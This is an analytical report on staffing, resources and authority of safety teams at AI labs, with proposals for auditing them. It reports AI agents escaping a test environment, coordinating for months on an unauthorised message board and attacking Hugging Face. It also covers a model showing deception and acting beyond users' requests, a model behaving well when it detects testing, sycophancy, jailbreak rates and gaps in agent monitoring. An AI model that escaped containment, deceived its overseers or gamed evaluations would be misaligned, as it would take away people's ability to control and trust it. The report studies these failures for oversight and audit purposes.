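Losing engineers probably matters at least as much at a lab as it did at X. Misuse filters need constant maintenance because users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. In OpenAI's tests, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of jailbreak requests for prohibited hacking help, and Astra refused 91.5%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other safeguards for when a model doesn't refuse, but engineers have to keep those up to date too.

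A platform that loses reviewers takes longer to answer users, but a lab that loses testers and keeps its launch date does less testing. Suppose a model needs ten weeks of one person's testing, and the lab has five testers and two weeks. If two testers leave, the remaining three can do only 60% of the tests before launch. Outsiders would notice no delay, whereas X's slower responses were visible in its median response times.

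Loss of knowledge is probably a bigger problem at labs because the teams are small. Fortune (2024) names eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left OpenAI after the two leaders of one safety team resigned in May 2024. Nobody has measured the effect of those departures. A Meta employee described the same loss of knowledge after finding that colleagues' teams no longer existed.

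The simulated relationship between the number of moderators and the harm they prevent doesn't apply to safety research. In the simulation, each additional moderator prevented less harm than the last because software put the worst posts at the front of the queue. Research has no such queue. One good method can improve every later model, and a team that is too small or lacks computing power may produce nothing useful.

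Counts of harm are also much less informative when the harm is rare. Suppose a lab with a full safety staff has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and cutting the staff raises it to 2%. The chance that four labs get through ten years without a catastrophe is:

*full staff: 0.99⁴⁰ = 67%*

*reduced staff: 0.98⁴⁰ = 45%*

A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the cuts were safe. By the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% significance level), distinguishing the risk with a full staff from the risk with a reduced one would take about 2,300 lab-years of data on each. Frequent harms, such as people using a chatbot to make abusive images, are easier to study.

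### How many safety staff the labs have

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. About 373 of the four labs' more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, work full-time on safety, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the count. Olson (2026) calls the figures "a rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

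The summary also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If the total is based on those numbers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them. X reported 2,849 trust and safety staff in May 2023, after its first cuts, but moderating posts takes far more people than testing models.

The count has no published definition of a safety role. It could include people who study how to make models follow human intentions (alignment), attack models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), or write usage rules. A lab could double its total by reclassifying jobs. Engineers who spend half their time on safety would presumably not count as full-time safety staff, however much they contribute.

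The percentage can also change even if the safety work stays the same. OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall by almost half.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures research instead of jobs. It describes its measurement as accurate but dubiously connected to what people want to know. A lab can publish a lot of safety research and still ignore its testers before a launch, or do important security work that it never publishes.

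### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to research how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power researchers need to train models and experiment on them.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never got close to the promised 20%, according to about six people familiar with its work. OpenAI also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra computing power between quarterly budgets. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

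One of the sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise allowed at least three readings, which differ in how much of the July 2023 compute the team would get each year. The last row uses invented figures that fit the source's description:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
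| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

Tech Brew cites a New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that figure is right, OpenAI would have broken its promise under the first two readings but not yet under the third. But OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, during the team's first year, so the team could not have received a large final instalment.

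The refused requests are stronger evidence than the percentages because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the promise. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, also wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The other sources were anonymous, and some may have resented the company. But they also had reason to stay quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened former employees with losing their shares if they criticised it.

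The team's influence seems to have depended heavily on Sutskever. He voted to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Five sources said the team's compute shortage then got worse, and that nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for more. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the start, so losing Sutskever's support can't fully explain the shortage.

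When OpenAI dissolved the team, it reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. A count of employees would not have shown the closure, or the months when the team had staff but too little computing power to use them well.

The effects of the compute shortage are harder to judge. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, and a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back more ambitious ideas. Those ideas might have failed even with enough compute. The case is good evidence that safety researchers need resources as well as jobs, but it can't show that the lack of resources harmed anyone.

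Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that they wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That is a reasonable research strategy, but it doesn't explain why the company had made the promise less than a year earlier.

### Teams that OpenAI closed or split up

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since then. The table draws on *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both from the news site TNW, and on Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

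| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders resigned |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for human-level AI | It closed when its leader resigned |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams |
| July 2026 | Safety teams in general | They began reporting to a head of both research and safety |
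| End of July 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denies |

The table may overstate the losses. TNW describes Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor, but according to Platformer the team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Moving seven people out of that team doesn't necessarily reduce safety research or testing.

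The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is mostly about what to call the change. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI's spokesperson said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither account includes layoffs, so the change matters more for authority and knowledge than for headcount.

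Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that merging safety with research would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Testers can change how engineers train a model if they join the project early, but can do little except object if they first see it a week before launch. Concentrating risk work in one central team can also produce warnings that the engineers building the model never act on.

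Critics argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product, because staff have more to lose by blocking a model when their manager is responsible for delivering it on time. When safety work is split among specialists, each may also find the risk in one area acceptable while nobody considers the areas together.

Both arguments are plausible, and OpenAI's experience doesn't settle the question. On 7 August, about a week after the reported split, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The new structure could evidently slow a model's release. But the old team may have designed the tests that led to the decision, so it is too early to say how well the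 new structure works on its own.

Turnover among leaders may do more damage than the reorganisations. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July after about two years in the role. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. The leader of Preparedness moved to narrower work on self-improving AI after only about five months. A new leader can inherit a team's documents but has to build up the kind of standing that Superalignment lost when Sutskever left.

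### Who can stop a launch

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. It withdrew the update within days and later called the launch the wrong decision.

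More testers would probably not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI already had the warning and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Twitter likewise launched paid verification against its safety team's advice. But overruling OpenAI's testers was easier to justify, because they had only a vague impression, while Twitter's team had made specific predictions.

The case also looks clearer in hindsight than it would have at the time. Suppose testers have doubts about ten of a lab's updates in a year, and one of those ten turns out badly. A lab that always followed its testers would hold back nine good updates to stop one bad one. That may be worthwhile, but nobody can judge without knowing how often testers object and turn out to be wrong.

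OpenAI gave safety tests more power in 2026. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. The company also paused some of its training that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September while some of its employees were uneasy. Two of them said publicly that they were "deeply" and "very" worried about developments related to the model, according to the newsletter Transformer, which called the launch irresponsible. Their statements don't establish that the safety team as a whole opposed the release, or that the company overruled anyone.

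A few weeks later, OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release it in October and that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

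Of these cases, this is the best example of safety testing stopping a product. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of what testers had found, even after the merger that critics expected to weaken them. It is unclear who had the final say. Safety staff had real authority if Jain could have stopped the release alone, but if Altman made the decision on Jain's advice, they had only influence, which might fail the next time. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after a serious incident in July, and a year earlier it might have released a similar model.

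Anthropic's leadership decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and said no incident had prompted it. In August, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios.

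A chief executive who cares about safety can do more in one announcement than a safety team can in months of arguing. But the chief executive can also reverse the decision, so the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic's safety staff could do if Amodei disagreed with them.

The delay may also have little effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, so the company loses less than six weeks of progress. The estimate doesn't cover the delay's stated purpose, which was to make the model safer through six more weeks of work.

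### Grok

The closest link between the platform cuts and AI labs is Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. xAI and X merged in 2025. Around the start of January 2026, users asked Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualised images, and it posted the results publicly on X.

The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted images of men and children, estimated about 3 million in eleven days. The daily rates are closer than the totals, at about 200,000 and 270,000 images.

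Moderators could not easily have dealt with these images after they were posted. Checking 270,000 images a day would take about 340 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, if each checked 100 images an hour, the speed that Tonneau and colleagues assumed for tweets. That is about a third of the moderators X had in late 2025, and the estimate excludes the time needed to find the images among all the others. Having Grok refuse to undress people in photographs would have prevented most of the harm without any reviewers. X announced such restrictions in mid-January, after the images had spread.

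xAI's two or three reported safety staff could hardly have tested every new feature thoroughly. But the figure probably excludes X's own trust and safety staff, who were responsible for what appeared on the platform. It is also a single number, so it allows no comparison between a period with more staff and one with fewer.

The risk was also easy to foresee, and one competent tester could have found it in an afternoon. The size of the team matters less than whether anyone at xAI or X had the power to hold the feature back. Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so a larger team might have warned of the risk and been overruled.

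Regulators acted much faster than they had over X's staff cuts. A sudden harm with visible victims is easier to act on than a gradual loss of moderators. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. The European Commission also opened one, partly to establish whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features, and that case is still open.

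### The break-in at Hugging Face

The main evidence against judging a lab by the size of its safety staff comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

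OpenAI had about 200 safety staff by the count published that spring, far more than xAI. Its Preparedness team, which was dedicated to catastrophic risks, also still existed at the time of the break-in, since the Financial Times reports that it closed weeks later. Together they were not enough to prevent a serious incident.

Safety staff may still have reduced the risk. OpenAI was running large numbers of capable agents and testing them on hacking, so it had far more opportunities for this kind of accident than a lab that ran fewer tests. Comparing labs would require the number of incidents per test, or a similar measure, which labs don't publish. A lab with few safety staff might also fail to notice an escape. TNW reports that the agents at OpenAI had coordinated for months before anyone caught them.

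After testing the system again, OpenAI concluded that the protections it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI had people who could build adequate safeguards but had not applied those safeguards to its internal tests, and hiring more people to improve the customer safeguards would have made no difference.

That summer, two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found a related weakness. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that when the tests began, the company was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. Since two people could find this gap in three weeks, a shortage of staff seems a less likely cause than nobody having had the time, access and instructions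 to look for it.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the break-in and held back certain larger runs for longer. It isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded monitoring, and restarted a large run on 28 August. Safety staff presumably did much of this work, so a large safety team may be more useful for recovering from an incident than the break-in alone suggests.

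The company also built a test from the incident, giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But even a well-staffed lab needs outsiders to check its results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put Astra in an environment resembling those behind the summer's incidents. Astra wrote malicious code and tried to manipulate people to solve a task, Transformer reports. Astra is also good at recognising when it is being tested, so its perfect score in OpenAI's test may partly reflect good behaviour under observation.

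### Why the cases can't give an effect size

Calculating an effect size, such as "halving a lab's safety staff doubles its rate of serious incidents", requires knowing how often things go wrong at labs whose safety staff are more numerous or have more authority, and at labs where they are fewer or have less. Those rates have to count the launches that went well, but news reports mostly cover failures and dramatic cancellations.

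Suppose newspapers report two harmful launches at labs where safety staff can stop a release and six at labs where they can't. The number of launches that nobody wrote about determines what this means:

| | Staff can stop a release | Staff can't |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful launches in the news | 2 | 6 |
| If each group made 100 launches | 2% harmful | 6% harmful |
| If they made 20 and 300 launches | 10% harmful | 2% harmful |

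The same eight news stories are consistent with either a threefold benefit from authority or a fivefold disadvantage. They also omit quiet successes, such as testers persuading engineers to fix a model before anyone has set a launch date, because then there is no delay to report.

Most of the cases come from OpenAI. They share a chief executive, commercial pressures and a group of employees willing to talk to journalists, so five cases from OpenAI are much less informative than one case from each of five labs. Labs that attract less attention may have closed teams or ignored testers without anyone outside finding out.

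The cases also differ in what went wrong. The Superalignment team lacked computing power, the GPT-4o testers lacked influence, and the Hugging Face break-in involved safeguards that OpenAI had not applied to its own tests. The results range from unfinished research to an attack on another company, so an average would have no clear meaning.

The models also became more capable. Astra could carry out attacks that OpenAI's 2024 models could not, so a safety team of the same size and authority faced a harder job in 2026. More capable models alone could cause a rise in incidents over those years, even at a lab that was adding safety staff.

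## How the numbers and authority of safety staff could be audited

An auditor with access to an AI lab's records could examine the launches that never made the news as well as the few that did. EU law already gives auditors such access at the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028. But most existing rules cover what a company must publish or document, and rarely whether it has enough safety staff or whether managers act on their advice.

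### What EU law requires of large platforms

The DSA text published by the Council of the EU covers staff numbers and authority in separate articles. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report how many people they dedicate to content moderation in each official EU language. They must also describe these people's qualifications, training and support. The European moderator counts for X and its rivals come from these reports.

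Article 41 of the DSA requires each company to have a compliance function, made up of one or more officers who check that the company obeys the act. The function must have "sufficient authority, stature and resources". Its head must be a senior manager who is independent of daily operations and reports directly to the company's management body, such as its board. The company can't remove the head without that body's approval. The head can warn the management body about risks, but Article 41 doesn't give anyone the power to delay a launch.

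Compliance officers are also separate from the trust and safety team, so a platform could give its compliance chief direct access to the board while dismissing most of the people who review posts. One paragraph of Article 41 does apply to those people, because it requires the management body to ensure "adequate resources" for managing the risks that the DSA covers. It doesn't define "adequate", so an auditor has to decide what that means for a given platform.

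Article 37 requires the company to pay for a yearly outside audit, give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. For each duty, the auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If any opinion is less than positive, the company has one month to set out how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or explain why it won't.

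Article 34 may be more useful for auditing the authority of safety staff, although it doesn't mention them. Companies must assess the risks of any new feature that is likely to have a critical impact before they deploy it, and they must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. An auditor can use these documents to check whether the company finished the assessment before the launch. If it finished a week after, the assessment can't have influenced the decision to launch.

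### What the platform audits found

Scott and Jahangir note that companies are still publishing the 2026 audits, so the most recent complete figures are from the 2025 round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. KPMG audits platforms under the DSA, so it is partly describing its own work.

| | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No overall opinion |
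|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall opinions on the 23 services | 1 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Opinions on single obligations | 79% | 15% | 6% | |

The share of negative opinions is 83% if one counts overall opinions and 6% if one counts opinions on individual obligations. The two figures are compatible because failing a few obligations is enough for a negative overall opinion. If a service had 30 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have an 84% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.94³⁰). Neither figure measures how serious the failures were, since a late notification to a user counts as much as a failure to limit a dangerous risk.

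At least 88% of audit opinions on each paragraph of Article 41 were positive, and all the negative ones concerned a single platform. Some auditors complained that companies had too little evidence of the compliance function's role, authority and reporting lines.

Auditors gave three negative opinions and seven positive ones with comments on Article 42(2), the rule that includes moderator counts. KPMG says this was because some companies hadn't published how accurate their software was in each language. It doesn't mention any auditor objecting that a platform had too few moderators.

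X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation in the 2025 audit round, although it had cut its moderators by 44% between November 2023 and mid-2024. Its overall opinion was negative only because of the European Commission's open investigations. An auditor can confirm that X reported its number of moderators correctly and that its compliance chief reports to the right people without assessing whether 1,275 moderators were enough.

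*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found the same weakness in the first round of audits. For the duties to assess and reduce risks, auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Companies were largely free to set the standard auditors judged them by. Auditors had some excuse, because the duties were new and had no agreed benchmarks.

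### Which rules reach AI labs

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated OpenAI's main product, ChatGPT, a very large search engine under the DSA, with extra duties due by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will therefore need yearly audits and a compliance function with enough authority and resources.

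It is less clear how much of OpenAI's safety work the audits will cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The paper argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission hasn't settled this. Safety work on models that OpenAI uses only internally probably falls outside the DSA.

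OpenAI also appears to be exempt from reporting on its moderators, because the text of Article 42 places that duty on platforms and doesn't mention search engines. The European Commission describes the duty as covering both on a web page, but warns readers not to treat the page as an interpretation of the law.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on staffing. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or by other means. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026.

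Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to assign clear responsibility for the most serious risks and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. One way to meet the first commitment is to have an executive who monitors these risks and doesn't also run research or product development. OpenAI put safety under its head of research in July 2026, so it would need a different executive to monitor these risks if it chose this option. The Code doesn't set a minimum number of staff or require companies to publish a count.

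California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, the framework must cover "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its procedures. A lab could satisfy this requirement by describing a safety committee of any size, even one that cannot stop a launch.

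The Illinois law adds an outside check, whereas earlier laws rely on what developers write about themselves, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the yearly audits must cover internal controls and governance, and that the law has rules on auditors' independence and fees. The law also regulates auditors' access and the publication of their results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

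| Rule | Staff numbers | Authority | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, large platforms | Moderators by language | Compliance function | Yearly |
| DSA, large search engines (including ChatGPT) | No count | Compliance function | Yearly |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | "Enough" resources, no count | Assigned responsibilities | No yearly staffing audit |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No count | Description of internal governance | None |
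| Illinois SB 315 | No count | Description of internal governance | Yearly from 2028 |

An Illinois auditor could check whether the safety committee described in a lab's framework meets. But if the framework doesn't specify a number of safety staff, the auditor will probably have no basis for objecting that there are too few. A lab that promises little may therefore pass its audit more easily than one that makes specific commitments.

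### How researchers measured authority at banks

Economists have already tried to measure the authority of people whose job is to restrain a profitable business. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, some banks had senior risk officers who could limit what traders did, while at others the risk managers had little influence. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of this difference for large American banks. It combines six facts:

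- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is one of its executive officers
- whether that person is among its five best-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether an independent director with financial experience sits on the board's risk committee
- whether that committee meets more often than those of other banks

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, combines the six facts into one score, weighting them so that the score captures as much of the variation between banks as possible. Banks disclose most of this information in public filings, so nobody has to judge whether a risk officer seems powerful.

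The researchers measured a bank's "tail risk" as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days. Banks with a higher score before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also followed by lower tail risk in the next.

But a cautious bank may both choose a strong risk officer and avoid bad loans, and it might have avoided those loans without the officer. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012) give this objection some support in *This Time Is the Same*. They found that banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis tended to do badly again a decade later, so a bank's appetite for risk seems to last.

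Ellul and Yerramilli partly answer the objection by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which controls for constant differences in caution but not for changes in it. If a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest loans in the same year, the promotion will appear to account for the whole drop in risk. The study is good evidence that the index identifies safer banks, but weaker evidence that promoting its risk officer would make a bank safer.

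An auditor could build a similar index for AI labs in a few days, but it would miss some of the most important problems. In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team would have scored well on rank and board access because one of its leaders sat on the board, yet the company was reportedly refusing the team's requests for computing power. To find that kind of problem, an auditor has to check how the company responded to requests from safety staff.

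Researchers also can't repeat the bank study with AI labs. There are too few labs for a statistical analysis, and the risk of a catastrophe has no daily measure comparable to a share price.

### Counting people and computing power

An audit would first have to define who counts as safety staff. Job titles are a poor guide, because a "research engineer" could be someone who tests a model for dangerous skills or someone who makes it faster. The auditor could instead list safety tasks, such as testing models before release, building safeguards, monitoring how people use the models, and researching how to control them. Staff would then estimate the hours they spend on each task, and the auditor would check a sample of the estimates against project records.

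Counting hours also accounts for part-time work, so ten engineers who each spend half their time on safeguards would count as five full-time staff. The auditor can count contractors the same way by taking their hours from invoices.

A company could still inflate its numbers by relabelling jobs. To detect this, the auditor can split the change in headcount into its parts:

*staff this year = staff last year + hired − left + reclassified*

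Suppose a lab reports that its safety staff grew from 100 to 150. If it hired 10 people, lost 20 and reclassified 60 existing employees as safety staff, the number under last year's definition fell to 90. The lab may have had good reasons to reclassify them, but their work hasn't changed, so publishing only the total would mislead readers.

Auditors could base the headcount on a definition in California's law, which gives whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab could then inflate its numbers only by extending legal protection to more people, and could limit that protection only by reporting a smaller safety staff. The definition leaves out contractors and people who work on less severe harms, so auditors would have to count them separately.

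The auditor should record how much computing power safety teams requested, how much they received, and when. A percentage alone isn't enough, as OpenAI's ambiguous promise of 20% showed. The age of the hardware matters too. A team that gets 900,000 hours on old chips that run at a third of the speed of new ones has received the equivalent of 300,000 hours on new chips. Every team at a lab wants more computing power than it gets, so a refused request doesn't prove neglect. The auditor would have to compare the refusal rate for safety teams with the rate for product teams.

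Automation makes headcount harder to interpret. A lab may use software to watch its AI agents and pass suspicious sessions to a person, so the same staff can oversee far more activity. But the number of sessions that need a person may also grow. Suppose software flags one session in 1,000 and ten people check the flagged ones, working eight hours a day:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions per day | 1 million | 10 million |
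| Flagged sessions per day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions per person | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time available for each | 4.8 minutes | 29 seconds |

In this invented example, headcount is the same in both columns, but reviewers have a tenth of the time for each case. An auditor should therefore report reviewers' workload as well as headcount. A smaller team could do the job well if better software flagged fewer harmless sessions. The auditor could check this by having experts review a random sample of the sessions the software did not flag.

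### Choosing which launches to examine

To measure authority, the auditor needs a list of decisions in which safety staff had, or should have had, a say. The list should come from engineering records of what the company deployed, because the safety team's own files would omit launches that never went through a safety review, and those may be the most important to find.

"Launch" should be defined broadly to include new models, new features and changes to safeguards. It should also include internal uses, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. The list should include cancelled and postponed launches too, because safety staff may have had the most influence on those.

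The auditor could examine every major launch and a random sample of the smaller ones. A small sample can easily miss cases where the lab overruled its safety staff. For example, if a lab overruled them on four of its 40 smaller launches in a year, a random sample of 10 would have a 30% chance of missing all four, while a sample of 20 would have a 5% chance. Reading the records of 20 launches takes longer, but few labs launch so often that a larger sample would be impractical.

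For each launch in the sample, the auditor would record:

1. when safety staff first got access to the model or feature, and when the company made its decision
2. how much of the planned testing they had finished by then
3. what they advised, in their own words, including any conditions
4. who made the decision, and what reasons that person gave at the time
5. whether the company met the conditions, and what happened after the launch

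The dates of testing and launch can show that safety staff lacked authority even when nobody objected. If testers got a model two days before its launch, they may not have had time to find problems. Auditors also need the original wording of any objection, because a later summary could turn "don't release this yet" into "some concerns". If staff attached conditions to a launch, auditors need to check whether they were met, since a company can accept advice to fix a problem after the launch and then never fix it.

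The auditor could search the engineering records for changes that refer to a safety test, to find improvements that safety staff achieved without a formal objection. An auditor who counted only formal objections could mistake a lab where people cooperate well for one where safety staff have no influence.

### An invented example: two labs with equal headcount

Suppose Lab A and Lab B each have 100 safety staff. At each lab, an auditor examines 40 launches and finds that safety staff objected to 10. Outside experts then read the evidence available at the time, without knowing how the launches turned out, and judge whether each objection was justified.

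| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 100 |
| Launches examined | 40 | 40 |
| Objections | 10 | 10 |
| Objections the lab followed | 8 | 3 |
| Objections the lab overruled | 2 | 7 |
| Justified objections | 5 | 5 |
| Justified objections the lab overruled | 0 | 4 |
| Unjustified objections the lab followed | 3 | 2 |

The two labs would look equal in a headcount, but the record of decisions shows that Lab B went ahead with four launches despite good reasons to wait, while Lab A went ahead with none. In avoiding such launches, Lab A made three unnecessary delays or changes, only one more than Lab B.

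Counting overruled objections isn't enough. If only two of the ten objections from Lab B's safety staff had been justified and managers had followed both, all seven overrulings would have been correct, and the managers would have judged the evidence better than the safety staff did.

Even a gap this wide could be due to chance. If the nine overrulings had fallen at random among the two labs' 20 objections, a gap at least this wide would occur about 7% of the time. The auditor should collect several years of data before ranking labs, and read the individual cases closely in the meantime.

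An audit could also encourage needless vetoes. If regulators praised labs for stopping launches, safety staff could look powerful by objecting to harmless products, and managers could cancel a few products they never intended to release. If regulators instead scored labs by the share of objections they follow, managers could raise that share by pressing staff to object only when they were sure to win.

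The experts' review reduces both problems because it gives no credit for an unjustified veto. They should also review some of the 30 launches that drew no objection. If they find serious risks there, the staff either missed them or didn't feel able to speak up. The experts will sometimes be wrong too, and a lab's own testers may know its models better. Having two experts judge each case separately would at least show how often they disagree.

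### Testing responses with planted reports

An auditor can check a company's records of how it handles problems by creating a problem and timing the response. On a platform, the auditor would publish posts that clearly break the rules, make them visible only to test accounts, and report them through the ordinary channel. The auditor should also report some acceptable posts, so that a platform can't do well by removing everything.

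The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested X in a similar way, but it had no results from before the takeover. An auditor who repeated the same test every few months would have a baseline when the next round of cuts came. The auditor should submit the test reports in several languages, on both weekdays and weekends. Spreading them over the year also makes it harder for a company to bring in extra reviewers just for the audit.

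An auditor is more likely to detect a problem if the test includes more reports. If a company loses track of 10% of reports, a test with 20 reports has an 88% chance of finding at least one lost report, and a test with 50 has a 99.5% chance. The auditor should publish both the median response time and how long the slowest tenth of reports took, because the slowest reports are the most likely to need a person.

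At an AI lab, the auditor could submit a working jailbreak through the channel for outside researchers. A more demanding test would be to run a harmless script that imitates an agent trying to leave its test environment, and time how long it takes someone with the power to stop the run to find out. This delay can be very long. At OpenAI in 2026, agents reportedly coordinated for months before anyone caught them.

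During a staged alarm, staff might shut down important systems or neglect a real incident, so at least one senior person at the lab has to know about the test and be able to end it. Frequent false alarms could also teach staff to respond slowly. A few tests a year would probably be enough.

### Interviewing staff

Interviews can reveal advice that nobody wrote down. If employees know an auditor will read their messages, some will move sensitive discussions to phone calls, and others will write objections mainly to protect themselves. The auditor should ask people about specific launches and compare their answers with the records.

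The company shouldn't choose whom the auditor interviews. The auditor could draw names at random from the personnel list and add people who worked on disputed launches. Former employees can speak without risking their jobs, but some may resent the company. Current employees may hold back to protect their jobs. If both groups independently describe the same refused request, and the records confirm it, the evidence is much stronger than any one of these sources alone.

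Exit agreements like the ones OpenAI once used can prevent former staff from talking, so auditors would need a written waiver from the company before interviewing them.

An auditor can check staff's answers to "When did you last ask for more testing time, and what happened?" more easily than their answers to "Do you feel that managers listen?" Feelings still matter, because a person who expects a manager to punish objections won't raise any. The EU's Code of Practice suggests anonymous surveys on whether staff are comfortable raising concerns. In a team of seven, however, answers about a particular project can reveal who gave them, so the auditor may have to combine the results of several teams.

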